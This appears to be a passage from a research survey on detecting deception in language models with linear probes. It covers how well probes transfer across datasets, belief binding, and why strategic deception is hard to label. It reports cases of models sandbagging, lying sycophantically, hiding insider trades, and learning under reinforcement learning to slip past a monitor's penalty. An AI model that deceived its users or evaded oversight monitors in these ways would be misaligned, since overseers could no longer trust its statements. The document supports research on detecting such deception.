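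Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote these replies and the small models only read them, so the labels describe another model's deception. The formats also differ, with free dialogue in the role-play data and multiple-choice answers in the sandbagging data. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99, which suggests that it used a shortcut. Predicting the labels only from which question collection each item came from gave an AUROC of 0.946.

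In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, the reversal depended on which tokens the probe used. Transfer from role-play to sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.221 when the researcher averaged activations over the whole reply and 0.577 when averaging over only the last four tokens. The study shows that high scores within a dataset can be misleading, but it is weak evidence that models represent these kinds of deception separately.

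### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that directions of every degree of generality coexist. They argue that a general direction can exist even when a probe transfers poorly. The part of the probe's direction that is specific to its training data may add noise on other data or work against the general part, as it does when truth probes fail on negated statements.

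They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with seven new datasets:

| Data | Example | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | A triangle has three sides | a false version |
| Empirical truth | Water boils at 100°C at sea level | a false version |
| Logical truth | 99 is less than 100 | a false version |
| Fictional truth | Peter Pan can fly | a false version |
| Ethical truth | The model says whether an action is wrong | the incorrect verdict |
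| Sycophantic lying | A user with a doctorate suggests an answer to a science question | agreeing against the model's own earlier answer |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A statement follows a request to pretend to be dishonest | a true statement, because the user expects a false one |

They also used the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging data. Each probe was a logistic regression on layer 33, with activations averaged over the reply.

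Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another; the definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank true and false statements in the wrong order. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

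### A cosine that predicts transfer

The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in how well one worked on the other's data. Ying and colleagues did much better with a version weighted by the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary along each direction. This measure, called the Mahalanobis cosine, explained 98% of the variance.

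The ordinary and weighted cosines can differ widely when some entries of the activations vary much more than others. Suppose activations have two independent entries, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second entry, which varies little, so they rank most examples the same way. Real activations also vary unevenly. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 200 of the model's 8,192 dimensions.

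The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B is the covariance of those scores. This makes the 98% less surprising, because one probe was trained on labelled test data and separates the two classes almost perfectly, so its scores are close to the labels. A second probe whose scores correlate strongly with those scores must also rank the examples well. If the scores are normally distributed within each class and the classes are equally large, correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give AUROCs of about 0.61, 0.79 and 0.97.

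The measure therefore explains why small ordinary cosines, like those in Azizian et al. and Armstrong et al., don't rule out transfer. Researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of deception, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that kind.

### Erasing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues then looked for general and specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all domains, scaled its direction *v* to length 1, and removed it from every activation by replacing *x* with *x* − (*v*·*x*)*v*. They trained another probe on what remained and repeated the procedure. This produced five perpendicular directions that each worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading.

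Next, they removed directions shared by only some of the domains. The main text and the appendix give different numbers for this stage. Finally, they trained probes on single domains. Most were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the rest, as expected of domain-specific directions.

Five general directions could come from fewer than five general features, or even from just one. The direction of a logistic-regression probe depends on the noise as well as the class averages, so it usually differs from the line between the two averages. Removing the probe's direction then leaves part of the difference between the averages, which the next probe can use.

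LEACE, a different erasure method, avoids this problem by removing everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. Ying and colleagues applied it to one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes. The other kinds could still be decoded perfectly, but their probes now transferred to only some domains, and which ones depended on the kind of truth erased. This is their best evidence for directions of intermediate generality, since erasing a single shared direction would have removed it from every domain.

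### Whether the joint direction is the model's own concept

The joint probe could succeed even if *g* did not exist. Suppose each of four kinds of deception has its own direction, perpendicular to the other three. For each kind, deceptive replies score 6 on average along its direction and honest replies score 0, while both average 0 along the other three. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe for one kind then has an AUROC of almost 1 on that kind and 0.5 on the others.

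The sum of the four directions still separates the replies by 6 points in each domain, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of only 2. This gives an AUROC of 0.98 in all four domains, even though the model has no general deception direction. However, the sum of any three directions would have an AUROC of 0.5 in the remaining domain.

Azizian and colleagues found much the same pattern in real activations. A probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as seven separate probes added together, and training on six tasks did not produce a good probe for the seventh. Leaving one kind of deception out of training is therefore a better test of a general direction. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, so its success on them doesn't show whether a general direction exists. The evidence for a general direction is better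 for the five kinds of truth, because probes trained on one kind worked on the others without joint training.

Another problem is that the expectation-inverted data labels true statements as deceptive, so a probe that works on both this data and ordinary facts can't be detecting literal truth. It may be detecting whether a statement is the one the prompt calls for. Von Klinski and colleagues used the same model but labelled answers by truth, and their probe also worked. The prompts differed, but the two results suggest that joint training can produce a linear probe that detects either truth or the expected answer across contexts, depending on how the data is labelled.

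Sycophantic lying involves another distinction. In Ying and colleagues' examples, the model agrees with the user in both the honest reply and the deceptive one, and the two cases differ only in the model's earlier answer. The deceptive reply may not be a lie, since a model that defers to someone with a doctorate may have changed its mind. Llama-3.3-70B switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident. The results hardly changed when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, but a model can also abandon a correct belief because an apparent expert disagrees.

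A direction could also qualify as the model's own concept if later layers used it. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by adding truth directions at layer 15 while the model compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the log of the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability by 0.05 (about a 5% increase in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease). The specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely, whereas the general one made both answers more likely.

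These effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge favours directions learned from facts. The direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may combine several specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring, but the model itself would not rely on it as a concept.

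Training a model as an assistant also seems to change how general its directions are. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-3.1-8B and the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues think this separation between sycophantic lying and the other kinds might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they have no experiment linking the two. In the Qwen models, the change appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights, so the result depends partly on how researchers fit the probe.

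### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most probe training data come from models that a researcher has told to deceive, while a monitor has to detect deception that nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact. Some prompts also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Others gave it an incentive to deceive but no such instruction, and a second language model judged whether it had deceived.

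At layer 35, the difference-of-means directions from the two settings had a cosine of 0.519 for replies that contained fabrications and 0.435 for omissions. Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.011. In the earlier derivation, a cosine of 0.519 corresponds to *s* ≈ 0.56, where transfer is weaker but not reversed.

The probes behaved roughly as this predicts, but with a large asymmetry:

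| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The last row gives Luikham's best result in this direction, from a probe trained on the last token of the prompt and applied to the reply. A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that a probe trained on instructed deception can rely on the instruction, which is missing from the spontaneous cases. Luikham also suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, and that noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting.

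Classifiers that distinguish between kinds of deception transferred much worse from instructed to spontaneous replies. A classifier trained on instructed replies correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies, so it must have labelled many deceptive replies as honest. The same kind of classifier trained on spontaneous replies correctly labelled at least 92% of each class of instructed reply.

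Steering with the instructed direction changed fabrication more than steering with the spontaneous one. The judge scored fabrication from 0 to 100, and replies to spontaneous prompts averaged 6.2 before steering. Adding the instructed direction raised the average to 84.8, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the fabricated replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. The high rate for random directions means that many of these fabrications were easy to disrupt. There were also few fabrications to begin with.

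As in the secret-bit game, the best directions for detecting deception were not the best for steering. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604. The instructed and spontaneous directions at that token were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, but each could change the model's replies in the other's setting.

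### Matching probes to kinds of deception

If deception has several directions, a monitor might do better with a probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-9B by changing the instructions used to train the standard probe. In place of a general request to be deceptive, they wrote 16 pairs of prompts for specific kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies, concealment and lying under pressure. They also wrote 34 pairs that varied the phrasing without targeting any one kind. Over ten test datasets, the average AUROCs were:

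| Probe | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best of the 16 specific probes for each dataset, chosen from the test results | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing the scores. The best of 16 probes will usually beat one fixed probe even if the probes differ only by chance. To check whether chance explained the differences, the researchers split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It was also the best there 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random choice. Much of the difference between probes is therefore real.

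Anyone monitoring a model would have to choose a probe before seeing any results, so Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them but ranked among the top three on only 8, compared with about three expected by chance. Knowing the kind of deception helps, but the named categories don't correspond neatly to directions in the model.

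The probes' scores also overlapped heavily. Scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, and the 16 probes fell into only four groups. This fits the graded view better than a separate direction for every kind of deception.

An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests that some of the gain comes from removing a confound. The model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about a software fault before two crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the standard probe flagged the reply as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe classifies the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which is the same confusion between truth and the expected answer that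 appeared in the ally and rival game.

### More styles in training

Some probes that fail to transfer can be fixed with more varied training data, without a separate probe for each case. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on ordinary test data but failed when the style of the text changed. After Kumar added several styles to the probes' training data at 4 and 27 billion parameters, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training. The larger models' apparent fragility had therefore come from the probes' narrow training data.

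This supports the argument that poor transfer does not rule out a general direction. It is also a better test than the joint probe, because the styles used for testing were new. But a change of style is smaller than a change from role-play to sandbagging. Probes still failed across domains in Kumar's experiments, and the choice of layer did not explain the failure.

Kumar also rejects a single deception direction, partly because one-dimensional probes scored only 0.61 to 0.80 while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. This inference is too strong, because a standard linear probe also reduces each activation to its position along one direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the ordinary data. The low scores show only that the dimension Kumar tested was not enough. The failure across domains is better evidence against a general direction.

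### Selecting the components that transfer

Instead of adding data, a researcher can restrict which parts of the activation a probe uses. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with principal components in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the earlier ones. Yoo and Skapars computed 100 components from role-play data in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on subsets of these components and tested the probes on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets.

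To find out how well this could work, they built each subset one component at a time, adding whichever most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. The probe's weights always came from role-play, and the final test used other examples from the target dataset. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

They also tried to choose components without target data. A language model looked at the eight role-play examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. This left 19 components. The AUROCs on the two harder datasets were:

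| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components from their descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. On the remaining dataset, the full probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

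Using only the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily did not improve transfer to the sandbagging dataset over using the full activations. When the probe instead used the components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the sandbagging dataset, with weights still learned from role-play, it scored below chance. This may be because some of those components separate honest from deceptive replies in opposite directions in the two datasets.

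The baseline probe, trained on role-play, scored 0.606 on sandbagging here. In the earlier test of five small models, the score for the same transfer in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was 0.157. That test used an earlier layer and processed the activations differently, so the reversal it found depends on the method and is not a fixed property of the model.

The search used labels from each target to choose a different subset of components for each, so the selected components do not form a general deception direction. It selected only five components for more than one target, although three of those five also received the language model's highest rating. Yoo and Skapars used one model, one layer and one source of training data, and did not test whether the components affect the model's behaviour. Their results suggest that role-play data contain parts of a signal shared with other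 kinds of deception, but that a probe trained in the usual way gives too much weight to the parts specific to role-play.

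## Deception as a combination of belief, assertion and intent

Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes, says and wants the hearer to believe, and why. A language model could represent each of these factors without having a feature for their combination. In that case, the deception directions that researchers find in different datasets might each track a different factor.

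### One sentence in four situations

Suppose a tax inspector is looking for undeclared cash in an office, and someone says, "The safe is empty." A clerk might say this by mistake, believing that all the cash went to the bank yesterday when it is still in the safe. The manager might say it as a line in a play she is rehearsing with the inspector, when both know the safe is full. She might be lying to make the inspector leave. Or she might have moved the cash to a desk drawer and say it when the inspector asks whether there is any cash in the office, in which case the sentence is true but misleading.

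| Situation | The sentence is false | The speaker disbelieves it | The speaker believes there is cash in the office | The speaker wants the hearer to believe there is none | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Fiction | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lie | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Misleading truth | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

No other column matches the last one. A column for "the speaker intends to cause a false belief" would match, but filling it in requires comparing two other columns. The clerk also wants the inspector to believe there is no cash, but this is not deceptive because the clerk believes it too.

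Deception is therefore the exclusive-or of two features: what the speaker believes about the cash and what the speaker wants the hearer to believe about it. As with truth in the secret-bit game, a linear probe cannot compute the exclusive-or from these two features alone. It can detect deception only if the activation also contains a feature for whether they differ.

A narrow dataset can hide this problem. In the insider-trading scenario, the model has always received the tip, so a probe could separate honest from deceptive reports by what the model intends its manager to believe, without comparing that with what the model itself believes.

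Deception also depends on why the speaker says something. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver also believes to be false. An alternative definition for AI systems, which may not have intentions, requires that the behaviour cause or prolong false beliefs and occur because those beliefs serve the system's goals. If, out of habit, the manager tells everyone that the safe is empty, even a colleague who has just counted the cash, she is not saying it for its effect on the hearer.

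### Misleading with true statements

A well-known example of a misleading truth comes from the American court case *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The examiner then asked whether he had ever had any, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

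Berger tested whether language models can choose such answers and whether truth probes detect them. The test had 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and a true but misleading one. For a question about which industry the chip maker Broadcom works in, the misleading answer was that the company originally made LEDs. The prompt told the model either to lie or to deceive without lying, and in some cases included two worked examples. The model then picked one of the three answers. The table shows how often each model picked the kind of answer the prompt asked for, which would be about 32 times by chance:

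| Model | Mislead, no examples | Mislead, two examples | Lie, no examples | Lie, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 22 | 30 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 67 | 65 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 74 | 72 | 62 |

Llama and Gemma could recognise a true but misleading answer once they had seen examples, while Mistral mostly chose honest answers. Recognising a misleading answer in a list is easier than composing one, so the experiment does not show how often these models would mislead people with true statements unprompted.

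Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,200 other statements. One version used bare statements, and the other used the same statements as replies to questions in a chat. The probes read attention heads, not the residual stream. Berger tested each version on the three kinds of answer in the matching format and measured what share it classified as false:

| Model | Format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
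|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | bare | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | bare | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | chat | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | bare | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | chat | 80% | 64% | 5% |

With bare statements, the probes flagged misleading truths 23 to 36 percentage points less often than lies. In the chat format, the gap was smaller, and for Mistral it reversed, although Mistral's chat probe was only 61% accurate on ordinary true and false statements.

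The probes flagged many misleading truths, which is surprising because a perfect truth probe would flag none. They can't have detected an intention to deceive, because Berger fed the prewritten answers to the models without the instruction to mislead. Berger suggests that the chat probes may have detected deceptiveness or what the answer does in the conversation. They may also have learned to detect whether a reply is the right answer to the question. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats was a true statement about what African predators hunt. Testing the probes on true answers that are irrelevant but innocent would help to separate these explanations, but Berger's data contain no such answers.

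Berger presents the results as evidence against Smith and colleagues' claim that detecting knowing falsehoods would be enough to catch all strategic deception. But Smith and colleagues had in mind a monitor that also asks follow-up questions and checks the answers. If the examiner had asked directly about personal accounts, Mr Bronston would have had to lie, confess or evade again. It is hard to know what to ask, though, because nobody has stated the false belief.

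### Binding a belief to its owner

Berger proposes training separate probes for what the model takes to be true and what it represents the other person as believing. A conflict between the two would indicate deception. But in the office example, the manager believes there is cash and the inspector believes there isn't. An activation that only recorded a manager, an inspector, a belief in cash and a belief in no cash would be the same if the two beliefs were swapped, so the model also has to store which belief belongs to whom. This is called the binding problem, and it also arises in representing "John loves the girl".

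Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts about where people live, for instance one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model adds a vector to each name and country that marks which pair it belongs to:

activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + *e*₁

activation at "France" = vector for France + *a*₁

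"Bob" and "Thailand" get *e*₂ and *a*₂ in the same way. The model identifies where Bob lives by matching Bob's marker to a country's marker.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by exchanging the markers. They estimated *a*₂ − *a*₁ by averaging over many texts, added it to the activation at the first country and subtracted it at the second. LLaMA-30B then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy relative to the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the markers on both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Markers from other tasks also worked to varying degrees. With three pairs, where guessing would give 33%, accuracy was 88% with the task's own markers, 71% with markers from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with markers from short biographies.

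These markers add to the other features, so neither activation needs to contain an interaction between features. But *a*₁ only means "belongs to the first pair", whoever is in it. The model represents the fact that Alice lives in France as a match between activations at two tokens, so a linear probe that reads only one of them cannot detect that fact unless the model has already combined the information at that token.

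Later work found more complicated mechanisms. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that markers based on position work well at the start and end of a list but become unreliable in the middle. There the models also rely on the content of the paired word and on direct pointers to the answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move between boxes, and probes on the last token of Llama-3.1-70B could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. Beliefs also change during a conversation, so a model may likewise not keep an up-to-date list of who believes what at any single token.

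### Propositional probes

A probe can take account of binding by comparing tokens. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built one for Tulu-2-13B, a chat model based on Llama 2. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Linear probes first identify the tokens that stand for a name, country, job or food. The method then assigns each attribute to the name with the highest binding similarity. For activations *x* and *y*, this similarity is

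*x*ᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *y*

where *U* selects 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions and *S* weights them. It multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from another, which a linear probe cannot do.

To find *U*, the researchers moved the markers of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could do no better than chance at identifying who lived where. They then calculated which small changes to a name and a country, made together, would raise the probability of the right answer. This shows which directions the model uses to match names with countries.

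The researchers compared the probes with asking the model about each person. They measured the share of texts for which all six facts were right, and the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts in both the recovered and the true set divided by the number in either.

| Text | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: Jaccard | Probes: all six right | Probes: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
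| Simple English sentences | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| English stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones, the Jaccard index on simple sentences fell to 0.33. A method that found every name and attribute but gave all the attributes to the same person would get the same score, since three of its six facts would be right, and its facts and the correct ones would together make nine different facts. The task therefore requires matching attributes to the right people as well as recognising the concepts.

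The last two rows show that the model can represent who does what even when it answers wrongly. Comparing the decoded facts with the answers would give a lie detector for facts stated in the text. But the probes only choose from fixed lists of 14 to 60 values per category, and the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third in texts about three people. The probes also decode facts about people, whereas deception requires beliefs that people hold.

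### The model's view and someone else's

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for such beliefs in Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The statement that the jug contains almond milk is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap.

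Noor's belief is therefore the product of two other features, whether the statement is true and whether she saw what happened. A linear probe given only those two features would do no better than chance at predicting her belief. Zhu and colleagues found that a probe could read what was true in the story from many attention heads, but most heads gave only chance accuracy for the character's belief. A group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80%, so at those heads the model has already combined the two features.

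Steering gave a similar result. Without steering, Mistral answered 33% of questions about characters' false beliefs correctly. Adding a direction for "true for the character but false in reality" raised this to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Adding a direction for the character's belief alone did not help; accuracy was 30%.

Zhu and colleagues treat the all-knowing reader's view as the model's own belief, although that view is only what is true in the story. Characters in a story also differ from the person the model is talking to. Still, the ability to represent others' beliefs does not seem to be limited to one small model. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that these representations improve considerably with model size and fine-tuning, and they used control tasks to rule out spurious correlations.

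A model may also keep the components separate until a task requires them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism that places copies of a marker at two tokens. If answering a later question requires a belief, attention heads use the marker at the later token to find the earlier token and retrieve the information stored there.

*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found a similar division in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The texts used say, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. A small set of directions controlled which colour the model gave when asked about Anna's belief. Exchanging values along these directions also changed answers about reality, by 87 to 95% of the full amount. The stored colour therefore does not seem to be marked as a belief or a fact.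 Other directions, at the token where the question is asked, determine which of the two the model reports.

If deception works the same way, a probe on the stored value could detect "blue" without identifying whose view it was. A probe at the end of a reply might also find nothing about the hearer's belief, because nobody has asked about it. A monitor could append a question such as "What does the inspector now believe?", but the model might work out the answer only because it was asked. Even a model that can answer may not have used that information when choosing its words. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that correctly predict someone's mental state do not always act in line with the prediction.

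### From intentions to algorithms

In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) discuss why finding more features might not solve this. Lewis Smith also wrote the essay on the strong feature hypothesis. The paper distinguishes two ways of describing a model. An intentional description explains its behaviour by beliefs and desires, as in "it hid the trade because it wanted to avoid blame". An algorithmic description explains how the network computes its output. Interpretability research produces algorithmic descriptions, but "strategic deception" is an intentional description.

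A concept like deception might correspond to a single feature inside the model. The direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request comes close to this, since an observer can read it to learn that the model has "decided to refuse". For deception, the equivalent would be a feature for the mismatch between what the model believes and what it is trying to make the hearer believe.

Angelou and Smith point out other possible relationships. Deception might consist of simpler states, each with its own feature. A model might represent the same belief in several overlapping ways and use a different one depending on how a question is worded. Or, as Smith suggested in an earlier essay, deception might be a pattern in behaviour with no feature behind it. They compare this last case to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories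 of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

One proposal is to study the abilities that strategic deception requires, including a model of the world, a model of itself, a model of the user, and long-term goals. Language models use these abilities in ordinary conversations, so researchers can collect examples without waiting for a model to scheme. Detecting these abilities would not by itself detect deception, because honest teachers and negotiators also model what other people believe.

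In the discussion below the essay, a reader suggested that if models represent simple facts in a readable way, a monitor could simply look up what the model believes and flag any statement that contradicts it. Smith doubted that this would extend from "Paris is in France" to judgements such as "this safeguard is adequate". He added that such a monitor would miss a speaker who says whatever the hearer wants to hear without caring whether it is true. Such a speaker may have no belief for the statement to contradict.

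Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. This standard lets researchers test for beliefs without first finding a feature for them, but the tests have to cover more than one situation.

### Why confident labels are missing

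Even if researchers found a perfect deception feature, they would need labelled examples to confirm what it represented. Smith and colleagues argue that the available examples are not good enough, because most can plausibly be explained without assuming that the model acted strategically.

They use animals to illustrate the problem. A stick insect misleads predators simply by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run out to play, perhaps only because whining has worked before. If it changed its approach when its owner looked sceptical, that would suggest it was taking the owner's beliefs into account. A poker player clearly bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Strategic deception is like the bluff, so identifying it requires knowing what the deceiver would have done if the hearer had believed something else.

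Many cases of possible deception by language models are ambiguous. In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This evaded the monitor's penalty, but the model may only have learned a habit of writing about those applicants in a more critical tone.

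In another case, a prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but it reads like a scene from a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote such prompts, it often answered AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real applications.

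Smith and colleagues also told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it that it could stop role-playing. The same message almost always ended the role-play in the MASK scenarios, and it also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement "You are Qwen" had changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its claim was false but honest. However, a model that was only obeying its system prompt might behave the same way, since "You are Qwen" doesn't tell it to role-play.

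Labels can also miss deception. In a MASK scenario about a church with rodents, the model admitted that the staff knew about the problem, the only fact the benchmark checked. It then invented reassuring details, such as a claim that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. The benchmark's method labels this reply honest, but a language model that read the whole conversation judged it deceptive.

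Animals are easier to interpret than language models because their goals are fairly obvious. If a dog wants food, its actions show where it believes the food is. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only actions are the statements being judged. An agent that edits files or moves money gives better evidence, because its actions can contradict its statements.

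Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the difficulty of labelling statements as deceptive. A model sometimes writes out a plan to deceive in its reasoning, which is enough to label the case as deception, but a detector trained on such cases may only recognise deception that the model has put into words. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model, but they then have to check that the model holds it. Games avoid the need to label individual statements. If two equally skilled players each win half their games, and one wins more when given a lie detector, the detector must provide useful information. But it might only recognise the other player's role, as the impostor detectors in *Among Us* may have done.

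### A summary feature or a reliable correlate

None of this rules out a general deception feature, and a capable deceiver might have reason to develop one. A model that hides something over several sentences has to keep its story consistent, leave out details that would give it away and be ready for follow-up questions. It could compare its own beliefs with the hearer's at every token, but the work on binding suggests that the relevant information is spread over many earlier tokens, so it would be simpler to compute the mismatch once and store the result. A single direction meaning "I am hiding something here" could be active whether the model hides cash, an insider tip or a failed test, and a linear probe could detect it.

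This argument is weaker for short replies, where there is little to keep consistent. The summary most useful to the model might also differ from the one a monitor needs. For a monitor, "keep the tip secret" would be too narrow, and "stay in character" would be too broad because it includes fiction. There is evidence that probes trained on different kinds of deception overlap only partly, which is consistent with a mixture of such summaries.

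A probe may be able to detect deception without a deception feature. Smith and colleagues note that questioning suspects works, to the extent that it does, because people tend to be more stressed when they lie, though lying does not require stress. Deception in a model could have a similar by-product that occurs reliably enough to be useful. In the discussion of the essay he wrote with Angelou, Lewis Smith agreed that a probe trained on labelled examples of bad behaviour might not require a theory of how intentions relate to algorithms. Another reader expected imperfect detectors to have great practical value.

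A correlate is useful only while it accompanies deception, and checking that requires labelled cases that rule out other explanations for a probe's score. The four situations with the safe could serve as a template. Researchers would give the model a fact and keep the wording of its reply the same while varying what it believes, what it wants the hearer to believe and whether both know that the conversation is fictional. A deception probe should score lies and misleading truths above errors and fiction. This should also hold for facts absent from the probe's training data, and when the false belief is that the safe contains cash rather than that it contains none. A truth probe would fail on the misleading truths, and a probe for dishonest characters would probably fail on the fiction.

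## Lie detectors tested across many kinds of lies

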